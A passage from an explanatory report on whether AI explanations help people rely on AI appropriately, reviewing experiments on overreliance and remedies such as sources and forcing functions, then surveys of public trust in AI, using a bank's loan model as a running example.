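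High trust can also go with less checking. In the fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* (2026), people judged claims with the help of an AI system that gave them a verdict, an explanation and the underlying evidence. Those who trusted the system more were more likely to follow its verdict and somewhat more likely to use its explanations, but less likely to use the evidence (a correlation of −0.29). One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". These correlations don't show that trust caused people to use the evidence less. But a company that wants users to check its system's answers shouldn't assume that a higher trust score is an improvement.

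People can also become more confident without becoming more accurate. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a small experiment in which people answered hard questions in three stages. They were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation. Their confidence rose over the stages, even though the explanation did not improve their accuracy. The researchers told participants that the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past. At that rate, participants would have done much better by accepting its answers.

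### Accuracy with and without explanations

In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) pooled experiments from 27 articles that measured how often people made the right choice. The results are in standard deviations, which measure how much people's scores typically differ from the average. If officers' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.5 equals 5 percentage points.

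People who received AI advice with explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people who received no advice. But that difference includes the effect of the advice itself. When Haag compared explained advice with the same kind of advice unexplained, the difference was only 0.09, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.16. In the bank's case, the first difference would mean about 5 percentage points of accuracy and the second less than 1. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the advice.

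Even the estimate of 0.09 may be too high, because the studies with a higher risk of bias found larger benefits from adding an explanation. Haag rated each study's risk with a standard tool that checks, for example, whether researchers assigned people to groups at random and whether they reported results selectively.

| Studies included | Effect of adding an explanation |
|---|---|
| All | 0.09 |
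| Low risk of bias | 0.05 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 |
| All except high risk | 0.07 |

Neither the low-risk result nor the result without the high-risk studies differs reliably from zero. The 0.28 is also uncertain, because only four of the 33 studies were at high risk. Studies with weak methods can still be right, but if explanations gave users a large and dependable advantage, the most careful studies should have found it too.

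The kind of explanation made no reliable difference either. Feature attributions improved accuracy by 0.11 and examples of similar cases by 0.07, while counterfactuals changed it by −0.02. Only the figure for attributions is statistically distinguishable from zero, but differences this large among the three would arise by chance about half the time (p = 0.49). The experiments measured whether people using the system classified cases correctly, not whether refused applicants learned what to change, which is much of what counterfactuals are for.

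Two reviews produced similar estimates of the average benefit of adding explanations. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) estimated it at 0.07, but covered only nine articles, too few to distinguish this from no effect. Haag's larger review gave nearly the same estimate with less uncertainty. The two reviews share some studies, so they don't independently confirm each other.

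Schemmer and colleagues also estimated that the true effect of explanations in a new setting would probably fall between −0.59 and 0.74. So explanations may help a lot in some settings and do real damage in others, even though the average effect is close to zero. Haag found less variation, most of it due to a few unusual results, but still concluded that the effect depends on the task and on how the system presents the explanation.

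Haag couldn't check whether more faithful explanations helped more, because most studies didn't report how valid their explanations were, or the studies differed too little to compare. An average over explanations of unknown faithfulness doesn't show what faithful explanations could achieve.

### People with AI compared with AI alone

The bank may also want to know whether officers and the model decide better together than either would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, though the researchers found signs that journals favour studies with this result. The combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

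Explanations didn't significantly change either result, and neither did telling people how confident the AI was. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers may want to put less effort into explanations and more into questions such as how to divide a task between people and AI.

The evidence doesn't quite support that advice. The studies with explanations also differed from those without in their tasks and participants, and results varied so much that a benefit as small as the one Haag found could easily be missed. Haag's comparison is more direct because each study included one group that received explanations with the advice and one that received the advice alone. Still, in both reviews, adding an explanation didn't usually make a person and a model perform much better together.

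The result depended more on whether people or the AI were more accurate on their own. When people were more accurate, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Ángel Cabrera and co-authors that used the same design for different tasks.

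| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who know birds well can probably recognise when the AI is wrong, but those who can barely spot a fake review have little basis for overruling an AI that is better at it, and they sometimes overrule it when it is right. This suggests an explanation will help a loan officer most if the officer knows something about lending that the model doesn't.

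If the model is more accurate than the officers, these averages suggest the bank would make fewer mistakes by letting the model decide alone. But accuracy gives every mistake the same weight. Vaccaro and colleagues note that it may be worth keeping people involved if they prevent rare but very damaging errors, and that some decisions can't be fully automated for legal or ethical reasons. In those cases, the number of model errors that people catch matters more than overall accuracy, and in the loan example that number fell from ten to four.

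### What the averages can't settle

In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), Berger, Burton and colleagues reanalysed the same studies as Vaccaro and colleagues and found a possible reason for the poor results. In most of the experiments, people never learned whether their decisions were right. They typically made about 30 decisions in one session, without practice. People who don't see outcomes can't learn which kinds of explanation tend to accompany mistakes.

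When people had explanations but no feedback, people and models together performed 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When people had both explanations and feedback, the combination performed 0.30 standard deviations better, but that estimate rests on only 24 results and its uncertainty range includes zero. None of the studies varied feedback within one experiment, so other differences between them could explain the gap. Adding feedback to explanations is promising but still needs a direct test. It would be hard to do in lending, because a loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays and never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

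Average accuracy also doesn't measure overreliance. In Haag's review, the loan example would count as a small success because accuracy rose from 80% to 82%. Raees and Papangelis looked for studies that directly measured whether people accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice, and found only 22 among 729 search results. These studies tested explanations and other aids, with improvements in seven studies, harm in five and no clear effect in six. A pooled average can't show why explanations sometimes make people accept wrong advice.

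These results also don't carry over easily to everyone who might read an explanation. In 20 of those 22 studies the participants were novices, who may respond differently from experienced loan officers. Haag's review covered attributions, counterfactuals and examples, so it doesn't show what happens when a language model writes a fluent paragraph of reasons. An applicant reading a refusal letter has no recommendation to accept or override, so her trust in the bank could change without affecting the accuracy that Haag and Vaccaro and colleagues measured.

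Given these averages, the bank has good reason not to assume that explanations will improve its officers' decisions. It could test this with its own trial on past applications and fill in the same table, but 100 applications would be too few. Only 20 of them would have wrong recommendations, so if the trial measured overreliance at 50%, the true rate could easily be 30% or 70%. The bank could add more applications that the model gets wrong, but officers who noticed the extra mistakes might become more careful than they are in their daily work.

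## Why explanations lead people to accept wrong answers and what reduces this

In the loan example, officers accepted 10 of the model's 20 wrong recommendations when they saw no explanations and 16 when they did. An officer might accept the extra six for several reasons. She may take an explanation as a sign that the model is good at its job. She may not check the explanation because doing so takes as long as assessing the application herself. Or she may think she understands the model when she doesn't. Each reason suggests a different remedy, but few experiments separate the reasons cleanly.

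### A sign of competence

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) had people make decisions on three datasets with help from an AI about as accurate as they were, so that they would gain little by simply accepting more of its advice. The AI's help improved people's decisions, but explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

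If people had used the explanations to judge the recommendations, they should have accepted more of the right ones and fewer of the wrong ones. The result suggests that many responded more to the presence of an explanation than to its content.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern with a language model's answers. They asked 308 people eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A fictional assistant called Theta suggested an answer to each question, and half of its answers were wrong. Each answer came with a paragraph of supporting detail, links to three sources, both or neither. The paragraph gave reasons to believe the answer and wasn't presented as an account of how the model had reached it.

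| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | People's overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

People accepted wrong answers so often partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. The wrong answers therefore tended to sound more plausible than the right ones. The differences between rows are more informative than the percentages themselves. Explanations made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones, while sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

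The content of the explanation had little effect on people's ratings. On a seven-point scale, they rated how well Theta justified a right answer at 2.58 without an explanation and 5.52 with one. For a wrong answer, the ratings were 2.81 and 5.51. An explanation also made people less curious. When Theta gave a wrong answer and no sources, 65.3% of people wanted to ask a follow-up question without an explanation and 27.6% with one.

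These results don't show directly that people thought the assistant was more competent. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, measured perceived competence with a questionnaire. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Everyone saw an AI's verdict, and about half also saw SHAP explanations. The researchers had tampered with the input data so that the AI was right only half the time. They counted how often people gave up a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one, which happened about once per person.

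Afterwards, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed, and how responsible they held it for the outcome. The researchers then fitted a statistical model of how these ratings related to people's mistakes. In the figures below, a positive number means people who found the AI more transparent took more wrong advice.

| Route from perceived transparency to taking wrong advice | Strength |
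|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through belief in the AI's competence | +0.211 |
| Through holding the AI responsible | +0.217 |
| **Total** | **+0.173** |

People who felt they could see how the AI worked were better at resisting its mistakes, as the designers of explanations hope. But they also thought the AI was more competent and felt less responsible for the outcome, and these two effects together outweighed the benefit. None of these perceptions reliably affected how often people took correct advice.

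This evidence for the mechanism is weaker than it looks in the table. The researchers assigned explanations at random, but not the feeling of transparency, and participants gave their ratings after making their decisions. Someone who has just deferred to an AI several times may call it competent to justify doing so. The correlation between being shown explanations and taking wrong advice was also weak, at 0.105, which is too small to distinguish from chance with 200 people.

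### The cost of checking

Suppose a loan officer needs ten minutes to assess an application herself and nine to check the model's explanation. Checking the explanation saves her one minute, while accepting the model's recommendation without checking saves her ten. If she is busy, she will probably skip the check, even if she doesn't think highly of the model.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh costs and benefits in roughly this way. In a simple version of the idea, checking is worthwhile when

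$$q\,L>c$$

where $q$ is the chance that the AI is wrong, $L$ is what the person loses by accepting a wrong answer, and $c$ is the cost of checking. An explanation can help by lowering $c$, but only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task without it.

They tested the argument in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some versions, it also showed its route as a highlighted line. Whenever the AI was wrong, this line passed through a wall, so anyone who traced the line could discover the mistake.

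The mazes came in three sizes. Highlighting the route made no difference to how often people accepted wrong answers in small mazes, which they could solve at a glance, and no reliable difference in medium ones. In the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, it clearly reduced overreliance and made people more accurate. Following a highlighted route through a maze that size is much faster than solving it alone.

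The researchers then made the explanation harder to use by giving every step of the same route in words ("left, left, up, right, down"), so people had to trace it on the maze themselves. These people accepted more wrong answers than those who saw the highlighted line, and about as many as those who got no explanation.

As predicted, people also accepted fewer wrong answers in large mazes when a correct solution earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. If the AI is wrong one time in five, checking is worth at most 10 cents per maze with the larger bonus and a fifth of a cent with the smaller. In the last study, people could give up part of their pay for an explanation. Out of 100 credits, they would give up about 19 more for a highlighted route than for a written one, so they seem to have known which was more useful.

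If any explanation makes an AI look competent, the useless written directions tested by Vasconcelos and colleagues should have led people to accept more wrong answers than no explanation did, but they didn't. However, the researchers had deliberately removed things known to affect trust. They gave the AI no name, called its answers "suggestions" and said nothing about its accuracy. Kim and colleagues gave their assistant a name and told people that it used technology similar to ChatGPT's. Explanations may make an AI look competent mainly when people already have some reason to expect competence.

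Vasconcelos and colleagues think effort can also explain the earlier results. In one task, Bansal and colleagues had people judge whether a text was positive or negative, which may be too easy for an explanation to save any work. Another task used questions from the American law school entrance test, and the explanations may have been about as hard to follow as the questions. This is a plausible reason why the explanations didn't help, but it doesn't explain why people accepted more wrong answers with them than without them.

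### A feeling of understanding

If people ignore explanations because they are hard to use, a conversation might help by letting users ask about whatever puzzles them. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this on loan applications. Its 306 participants judged whether ten applicants were creditworthy, using eleven facts about each. They first decided alone and named the three facts that had influenced them most. Then they saw a recommendation from a model that was right 70% of the time, and could change their decisions.

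One group saw only the recommendation. A second could browse five kinds of explanation on a dashboard, including SHAP values, a counterfactual and a tool for changing the applicant's details and rerunning the model. Two groups got the same explanations through a scripted chat, which for one of them referred back to the facts participants had named. The last group could ask a language model any question, and it ran the explanation tools and described the results in its own words.

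| | Kept a right decision against wrong advice | Gave up a wrong decision for right advice | Final accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 57% | 35% | 62% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 29% | 50% | 65% | 34 min |
| Scripted chat | 23% | 60% | 67% | 52 min |
| Chat about the user's own reasons | 26% | 52% | 64% | 45 min |
| Language model | 11% | 48% | 63% | 62 min |

When the model contradicted people who had been right, those given no explanations kept their decision more than half the time, while those with the language model did so about one time in nine. The differences in final accuracy were not significant, and every group would have done better by accepting all the recommendations. The group with the language model spent nearly three times as long as the group without explanations and reached practically the same accuracy.

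He and colleagues suggest that the explanations produced an illusion of explanatory depth, the belief that one understands how something works in more detail than one does. Many people are sure they know how a zip works until someone asks them to describe it. An officer with this illusion would accept a wrong recommendation because she thinks she has checked it.

The results give some support for this. When people in the language-model group named the most important facts, their choices matched the model's SHAP ranking significantly less well than those of the other groups given explanations. Yet they rated their explanations about as clear, complete and useful as the other groups rated theirs, so they seem to have learned less about the model without noticing.

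But the experiment measured the illusion only indirectly, by comparing the SHAP ranking with the facts people said had influenced their own decisions. Someone who understood the model perfectly but disagreed with it would have scored badly. The researchers could have measured the illusion directly by asking people to rate their understanding, predict the model's decisions on new applicants, and then rate their understanding again. They also added the language-model group to the preregistered design later.

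The results also fit the other mechanisms. A fluent chat may seem like competent advice, and after an hour of working through loan applications, many people would be glad to accept an answer. The mechanisms probably reinforce one another. Whichever matters most, more pleasant and flexible explanations did not make people better at spotting mistakes.

### Doctors and quiz champions

All of these experiments used members of the public, who may know too little to question a model's confident answer. Doctors should be better able to do so. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 hospital clinicians in the United States to judge whether patients with breathing failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The clinicians read a description of each patient, including a chest X-ray, and consulted AI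 models, some ordinary and others deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. Half the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

| | Change in diagnostic accuracy from 73% without AI |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with heatmap | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
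| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 points |

A biased model did far more harm than an ordinary one did good, and the heatmaps did not reliably protect against that harm. The difference of about two points between the last two rows could easily be chance (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2). The experiment shows that doctors can follow a model's advice even when they can see evidence of its error. A heatmap might show that a model had diagnosed pneumonia from the density of a patient's bones, but the clinician has to notice that the model should not have relied on them. The heatmaps didn't increase the harm either, so this experiment is not evidence that explanations mislead doctors.

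Heatmaps did improve the performance of factory workers and radiologists in the preregistered experiments mentioned earlier. These professionals inspected products and images for visible faults, so a heatmap could direct them to something they could judge for themselves.

Experts in a different field did much better than the clinicians at resisting bad advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) recorded 23 experienced quiz players, some of whom had appeared on national game shows, in 24 competitive matches. For part of each match, teams agreed on their own answer, saw answers from two AI systems, each with an explanation and a confidence score, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Someone who used hindsight to pick the better of the two AI answers on every question would have been right 77.6%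 of the time.

The teams gave up a right answer for a wrong one only 1.7% of the time. More often, in 3.9% of cases, they kept a wrong answer when an AI had offered the right one. These figures aren't directly comparable with those in the other experiments, because Kim and colleagues counted every wrong answer that people accepted, even when people had no answer of their own. But the figures do show that people can take a lot of advice from an AI without being misled very often.

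Explanations were probably not the main reason teams changed their answers. A researcher who watched the recordings noted that teams relied on agreement between the AIs in 54.8% of these changes, on the players' own knowledge in 35.0%, and on explanations in 4.4%. The players knew a lot about the subject, could argue with teammates, and wanted to win. A loan officer working alone late in the day has fewer of these advantages.

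### Making people decide first

The best-known remedy is to make people think before they can accept the AI's advice. Designers call such measures cognitive forcing functions. For example, a system may ask for the user's own decision first or delay showing an explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues report that in an experiment by Buçinca and co-authors, people accepted fewer wrong recommendations with these measures than with ordinary explanations.

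The measures also made people accept fewer correct recommendations, which offset some of the benefit. Participants tended to perform best with the designs they trusted and liked least, so a company that chooses designs by user satisfaction may choose ones that lead to worse decisions.

Deciding first is not enough by itself. In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, everyone decided first and had to give reasons, yet most people with explanations still gave up right decisions when the model disagreed. The car-price experiment also recorded people's own judgements first. The quiz teams followed much the same procedure but kept 98% of their right answers. None of these studies compared deciding first with not doing so, but the contrast suggests that a first answer protects people only if they have good grounds for it. Someone who has only guessed that an applicant is creditworthy has little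 reason to defend the guess.

People can also be reluctant to give up their first answer. When a quiz team and one AI gave the same wrong answer and a second AI gave the right one, the team failed to switch 64.5% of the time. The agreement felt like confirmation, although it often meant only that both had made the same mistake.

For a bank, then, asking officers to decide first seems best suited to experienced staff and difficult cases. Officers have to make a full assessment, which may take up most of the time the bank hoped to save by using a model. Requiring a decision on every routine application would also give them a reason to enter anything just to reach the next screen.

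### Giving part of the explanation, or marking the mistake

Another approach is to show only part of the explanation. In one of the maze studies, Vasconcelos and colleagues ended the highlighted route where it hit a wall, so the route for a wrong answer was incomplete. The 16 people who saw these incomplete routes accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw no explanation, but did not clearly differ from people who saw the whole route.

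Another 15 people saw the whole route, but with everything after the wall in blue, and they accepted no wrong answers. This is a very small group, but the result counts against the idea that people defer to machines by reflex, because these people didn't follow the AI when they could see at a glance that it was wrong.

This would be difficult to build into a real system. The researchers could mark the mistake because they already knew where it was. A program that could detect that its route crossed a wall could find another route instead. Partial marking could still be useful where a system cannot produce the right answer but can detect a warning sign, such as two contradictory statements in an explanation.

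Three of the twelve explanations that Kim and colleagues had generated for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves in this way. In one, the stated share of South Americans living in Brazil was more than two thirds, but the population figures given, about 213 million out of 430 million, put it just under half. People accepted 83.3% of the wrong answers with consistent explanations and still accepted 69.7% of those whose own explanations disproved them. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so differences between the questions may account for some of the gap. Highlighting such contradictions might help more people notice them.

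### Sources

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, sources worked best of the features tested. Sources alone cut the acceptance of wrong answers by ten percentage points, while an explanation raised it by almost five. Sources let people check a claim against something the assistant hadn't written.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a link reached the right answer only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% when they had links but ignored them. People who choose to check may be more careful anyway, so the links may not explain the whole difference.

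Using sources takes time. When the answer was wrong and had no explanation, people spent an average of 1.39 minutes on a question with sources and 0.89 minutes without. Adding an explanation to the sources raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%, undoing most of the sources' benefit. People may feel less need to open a link when the explanation has already told them what they want to know. Kim and colleagues suggest placing sources above the explanation.

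The sources in the experiment were also unusually good. The researchers had checked that they were real and relevant, and found them mostly accurate, whereas assistants sometimes cite pages that don't exist or don't support the claim. Several participants said that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible, so bad sources could easily lead people to accept wrong answers, as explanations did in this experiment.

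### Confidence scores

A system can also show a confidence level with each answer. This takes users little effort, since they only have to read a number, and it would be very useful if the number were well calibrated, meaning that answers given with 90% confidence were right about 90% of the time.

In the quiz matches, an AI's confidence was often a poor guide to whether its answer was right. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. An AI called RodeRunner reasoned correctly but got the arithmetic wrong and answered carbon with 93% confidence. The other AI, Magicarp, correctly answered nitrogen with 87% confidence. When teams based their choice on confidence, they were right only 52.3% of the time, compared with 92.4% when they used their own knowledge.

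Part of the problem was that each AI calculated its scores differently, so 93% from one did not mean the same as 93% from another. A bank with a single loan model could check its scores against past repayments and correct them. But scores that were accurate for last year's applicants may be wrong after the economy changes, and a loan officer who has learned to rely on them would have no warning.

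### Telling people where the model fails

A bank could instead train its officers to expect certain mistakes. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tried this with 418 people in the United Kingdom and an AI that estimates whether a mark on the skin is melanoma. Participants rated their trust in 15 predictions, each shown with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a heatmap. Beforehand, some had seen no examples of the AI's predictions, some had seen confident or unconfident ones, and one group had also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction.

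People who received the warning scored higher on a question about the AI's limitations. But the warning had no lasting effect on their trust in the system as a whole once the researchers adjusted for how trusting people were to begin with. It affected ratings of individual predictions, but not consistently. Which 15 cases a person saw mattered much more. On average, the cases accounted for about 31% of the variation in how closely people's trust in the predictions matched the AI's performance, and the introduction added about 3%.

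People didn't get better at judging the AI over the 15 cases either, but nobody told them which predictions were right. The quiz players, who could follow how the AI systems were doing during each match, did improve: when the two AIs disagreed, teams picked the right one 27.1% of the time early on and 75.0% later. In another part of the game, they could silence an AI that kept interrupting with wrong answers, and eight of the nine teams gained points by doing so. Only 9% of these decisions came at the best moment, but the teams still gained 79% of the points that perfect timing would have earned.

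Ventura and colleagues measured trust, not reliance, so the warned group might have relied on the AI differently even if its trust ratings didn't show it. The participants' answers about trust, trustworthiness and accuracy were also almost interchangeable. The results still suggest that a page of warnings at the start is a weak remedy for laypeople. The warning about blurred photographs described a real weakness, but participants couldn't use it to tell which of the 15 predictions was wrong.

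### When an explanation makes an answer easier to check

The most successful designs gave people a quick way to recognise a wrong answer. With a highlighted route, they can see whether it hits a wall, and with a good source, they can look up a fact. In the quiz matches, explanations that cited specific clues from the question helped teams abandon wrong answers 12% more often. SHAP values don't provide a similar check, because they show an officer how much debt contributed to a score, which would look much the same whether the score was right or wrong.

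The evidence suggests that an explanation reduces overreliance when it makes the answer easier to check, but some results don't fit this well. It is easy to see that 213 million is less than two thirds of 430 million, yet people accepted more than two thirds of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves. Most participants ignored links that were one click away. Showing the clinicians a heatmap didn't reliably protect them from a biased model. Even an easy check only helps people who make it and know what a mistake would look like.

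Other measures besides explanations can also reduce overreliance. Forcing functions can work by making it harder to accept an answer without thinking, even if they don't make the answer easier to check. In the maze tasks, higher pay reduced overreliance with no change to the explanation. The quiz teams mostly relied on what they already knew. Explanations therefore seem to help mainly by making answers easier to check, but people also need the time, knowledge and motivation to check them.

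Lending is harder because a loan officer often can't check the answer. People can verify a maze's exit or Brazil's population, but nobody knows on the day of the application whether the applicant will repay. If the explanation cites three late payments, the officer can look at the file and may find that there was only one, or that the bank caused the delay. She can also object if the model relied on a postcode. These checks would catch some of the 20 wrong recommendations. Others will be based on accurate records and sensible reasons, and no explanation of the model's decision will show her which ones they are.

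## What shapes the public's trust in AI

A loan officer sees the model's recommendations every day and may get an explanation with each one. Most of the public sees neither. Someone who has never applied to the bank may still have an opinion on whether it should use a model to assess applicants. She has to base that opinion on something else, such as her view of banks, a friend's experience or a scandal she read about.

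Her opinion is therefore likely to be partly an opinion of the bank. In a 2026 survey reported by DIGIT, a technology news site, 75% of 1,000 UK adults could not name one way the public sector uses AI. They could still say which organisations they trusted to use it responsibly, according to Government Transformation's *Majority of UK adults unaware of how government uses AI, research finds*.

| Organisation | Trusted to use AI responsibly |
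|---|---|
| National Health Service | 63% |
| Retailers | 60% |
| Banks | 55% |
| Consumer technology companies | 54% |
| Local government | 44% |
| Central government | 39% |

These figures should be closer together if people were rating only the technology, since a bank and a tax office can buy much the same software. Some of the gap may reflect what each organisation does with AI, because a bad shopping recommendation matters less than a wrong accusation of benefit fraud. But that doesn't explain why the health service, whose mistakes can kill people, came first.

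### Hopes and worries in the surveys

The largest surveys find that many people are both hopeful and nervous about AI. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in March and April 2025. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 59% agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, and 52% that such products make them nervous. These figures add up to 111%, so at least 11% of respondents agreed with both statements.

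Countries differ most on whether governments can keep AI under control. On average, 54% of people trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, but the share ranged from 31% in the United States to 81% in Singapore. In a 2025 survey of 25 countries by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China.

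Comparisons between countries need care. Stanford HAI warns that the Nigerian respondents to one large online survey were mostly city-dwellers with above-average education, which may make the country look keener on AI than it is.

*Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026), by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, provides the most detailed evidence on public trust in government use of AI. The OECD's 2025 survey asked people to imagine government agencies using AI in the future and to rate, from 0 to 10, their confidence that the agencies would achieve each of six outcomes. The OECD counted a rating of 6 or more as confident.

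| Outcome | Confident |
|---|---|
| Services better tailored to people's needs | 43% |
| Lower costs | 42% |
| Humans oversee and make the final decision in critical areas | 37% |
| Fair and unbiased treatment | 35% |
| Transparency about how and where agencies use AI | 34% |
| Protection of personal information | 32% |

More people expected AI to make government efficient than expected it to be fair or open. The largest group, 35% of people, had confidence in none of the six outcomes. That share was above 40% in the United Kingdom, Ireland, Norway, Estonia and several other countries, while people in Korea and Switzerland were much more positive. For each outcome, up to a quarter of people gave a neutral answer or said they didn't know. Many of the other answers may not be very firm either, since people had to make a forecast about systems most of them haven't encountered.

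People can use AI without trusting it to make decisions about them. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of US adults had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, but that they were far less comfortable with AI that makes decisions about them. These findings are consistent, because someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe can ignore the answer, while a loan applicant can't ignore a refusal.

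### Trust in whoever is in charge

The OECD also looked at how people who are confident about government AI differ from those who aren't. It counted how many of the six outcomes each person was confident about, and compared people in the same country with similar age, education and knowledge of AI.

People who thought their government would regulate new technologies appropriately were confident about 0.75 more outcomes than people who didn't, the strongest link with any opinion about government. The difference was 0.39 for people who expected their country to reduce greenhouse gas emissions and 0.25 for people who believed that agencies use personal data only for legitimate purposes.

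The result for emissions is the most revealing because emissions have nothing to do with AI. People's views of climate policy predicted their views of government AI better than their views of how agencies handle data did, even though the AI would use that data. Many people seem to answer questions about government AI based on whether they trust the government.

In the survey, people who trust public institutions more are also more positive about government AI. The OECD suggests that better governance could therefore increase confidence in AI. That may be right, but the survey can't show it, because each person gave all their answers at one sitting, and someone who generally views officials favorably or tends to give high scores will do so throughout. Trust in government also doesn't explain the differences between countries, since countries with higher trust in public institutions aren't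 consistently more positive about government AI.

In a British survey for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two research organisations, 72% of people said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in the previous survey, as National Technology News' *72% of UK public say new laws would ‘boost comfort’ with AI* reports. The survey is better than most because it reached more than 3,500 people, and NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* explains that they came from a probability panel, which recruits people at random instead of accepting volunteers. But respondents were predicting how they would feel about laws that didn't yet exist.

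### Trust in the makers

People can find a product useful and still distrust the company that sells it, and pollsters now ask about the two separately. In November 2026, YouGov asked Americans about the heads of major AI companies without mentioning their products (*How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders*, 2026). Hale's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (2026) reported that three in five Britons said they weren't fans of the AI giants. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust* (2026) reported that surveys in both Europe and America found even less trust in AI's makers than in AI.

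People's trust in a tool can depend mainly on who made it, even when the tool is well explained. Atf and Lewis describe a case from Vienna, where the researchers Cech and Wagner worked with residents of Aspern Seestadt, a new district, to build a digital tool that showed people their personal carbon footprint. The tool came with a full account of its data sources, calculations and limitations. Residents said they valued this openness, but the details made little difference to their experience or to whether they intended to use the tool. They trusted it mainly because researchers had built it and no company stood to profit.

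By the definition used earlier, this trust was only partly justified. Makers with nothing to sell have less reason to flatter or mislead, so it was sensible for the residents to believe that the tool was made honestly. They had little reason to believe that its calculations were correct, since well-meaning researchers can get a footprint wrong, and residents would presumably have trusted a faulty version just as much. They had also helped to design the tool, which most people never do with a bank's model. And because the tool wasn't used to refuse them anything, they might have read the calculations less closely than they would have if a bank had used their footprints to deny them loans.

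### Failures in the news

Many people first hear of a government algorithm when it goes wrong. The OECD reports that Dutch authorities wrongly accused 26,000 families of benefit fraud after an algorithm disproportionately flagged people with dual nationality or a migrant background. The British Post Office wrongly prosecuted hundreds of its sub-postmasters because an accounting system showed shortfalls that didn't exist. That system didn't use AI, but people may conclude from both cases that officials believed a computer over the people they accused. Explaining how some other model works does little to address that worry.

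Distrust can lead people to withhold their data. When the NHS planned to share family doctors' records more widely in 2021, more than a million people opted out and the plan was shelved, according to ITPro's *UK gov says media reports to blame for public distrust of AI*. An opt-out is better evidence about trust than a questionnaire answer, because these people had their medical records at stake.

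Lack of knowledge about AI may partly explain such reactions, but the evidence is mixed. In the OECD survey, people who said they could explain AI to others were confident about 0.74 more outcomes, on average, than people who didn't know what it was. However, the third round of the UK government's *Public attitudes to data and AI* found that the public had become more pessimistic about AI's effect on society as its understanding and experience of AI grew. Both findings can be true because the surveys made different comparisons. The OECD compared different people at one time, and people who take an interest in AI may also be more inclined to like it. The British survey compared the whole public at different times, while everyone saw the same news. People best remembered stories about data breaches and leaks.

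People have also grown more worried about particular uses of AI. The MJ, a British magazine for local government, reports that the share of people concerned about AI assessing who is eligible for welfare rose from 44% to 59% in two years.

### What people say about explanations

Most people say they want to know more when asked directly. In the Ipsos survey, 79% agreed that products and services using AI should have to disclose it. In 2026, Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC, asked 1,504 adults which conditions an organisation must meet before it lets AI make a decision that might affect them. According to the OAIC's *Digital technologies*, 70% chose the right to request information about how AI decisions are made. Even more chose conditions about their data. For example, 80% chose limits on how long outside AI providers can keep it.

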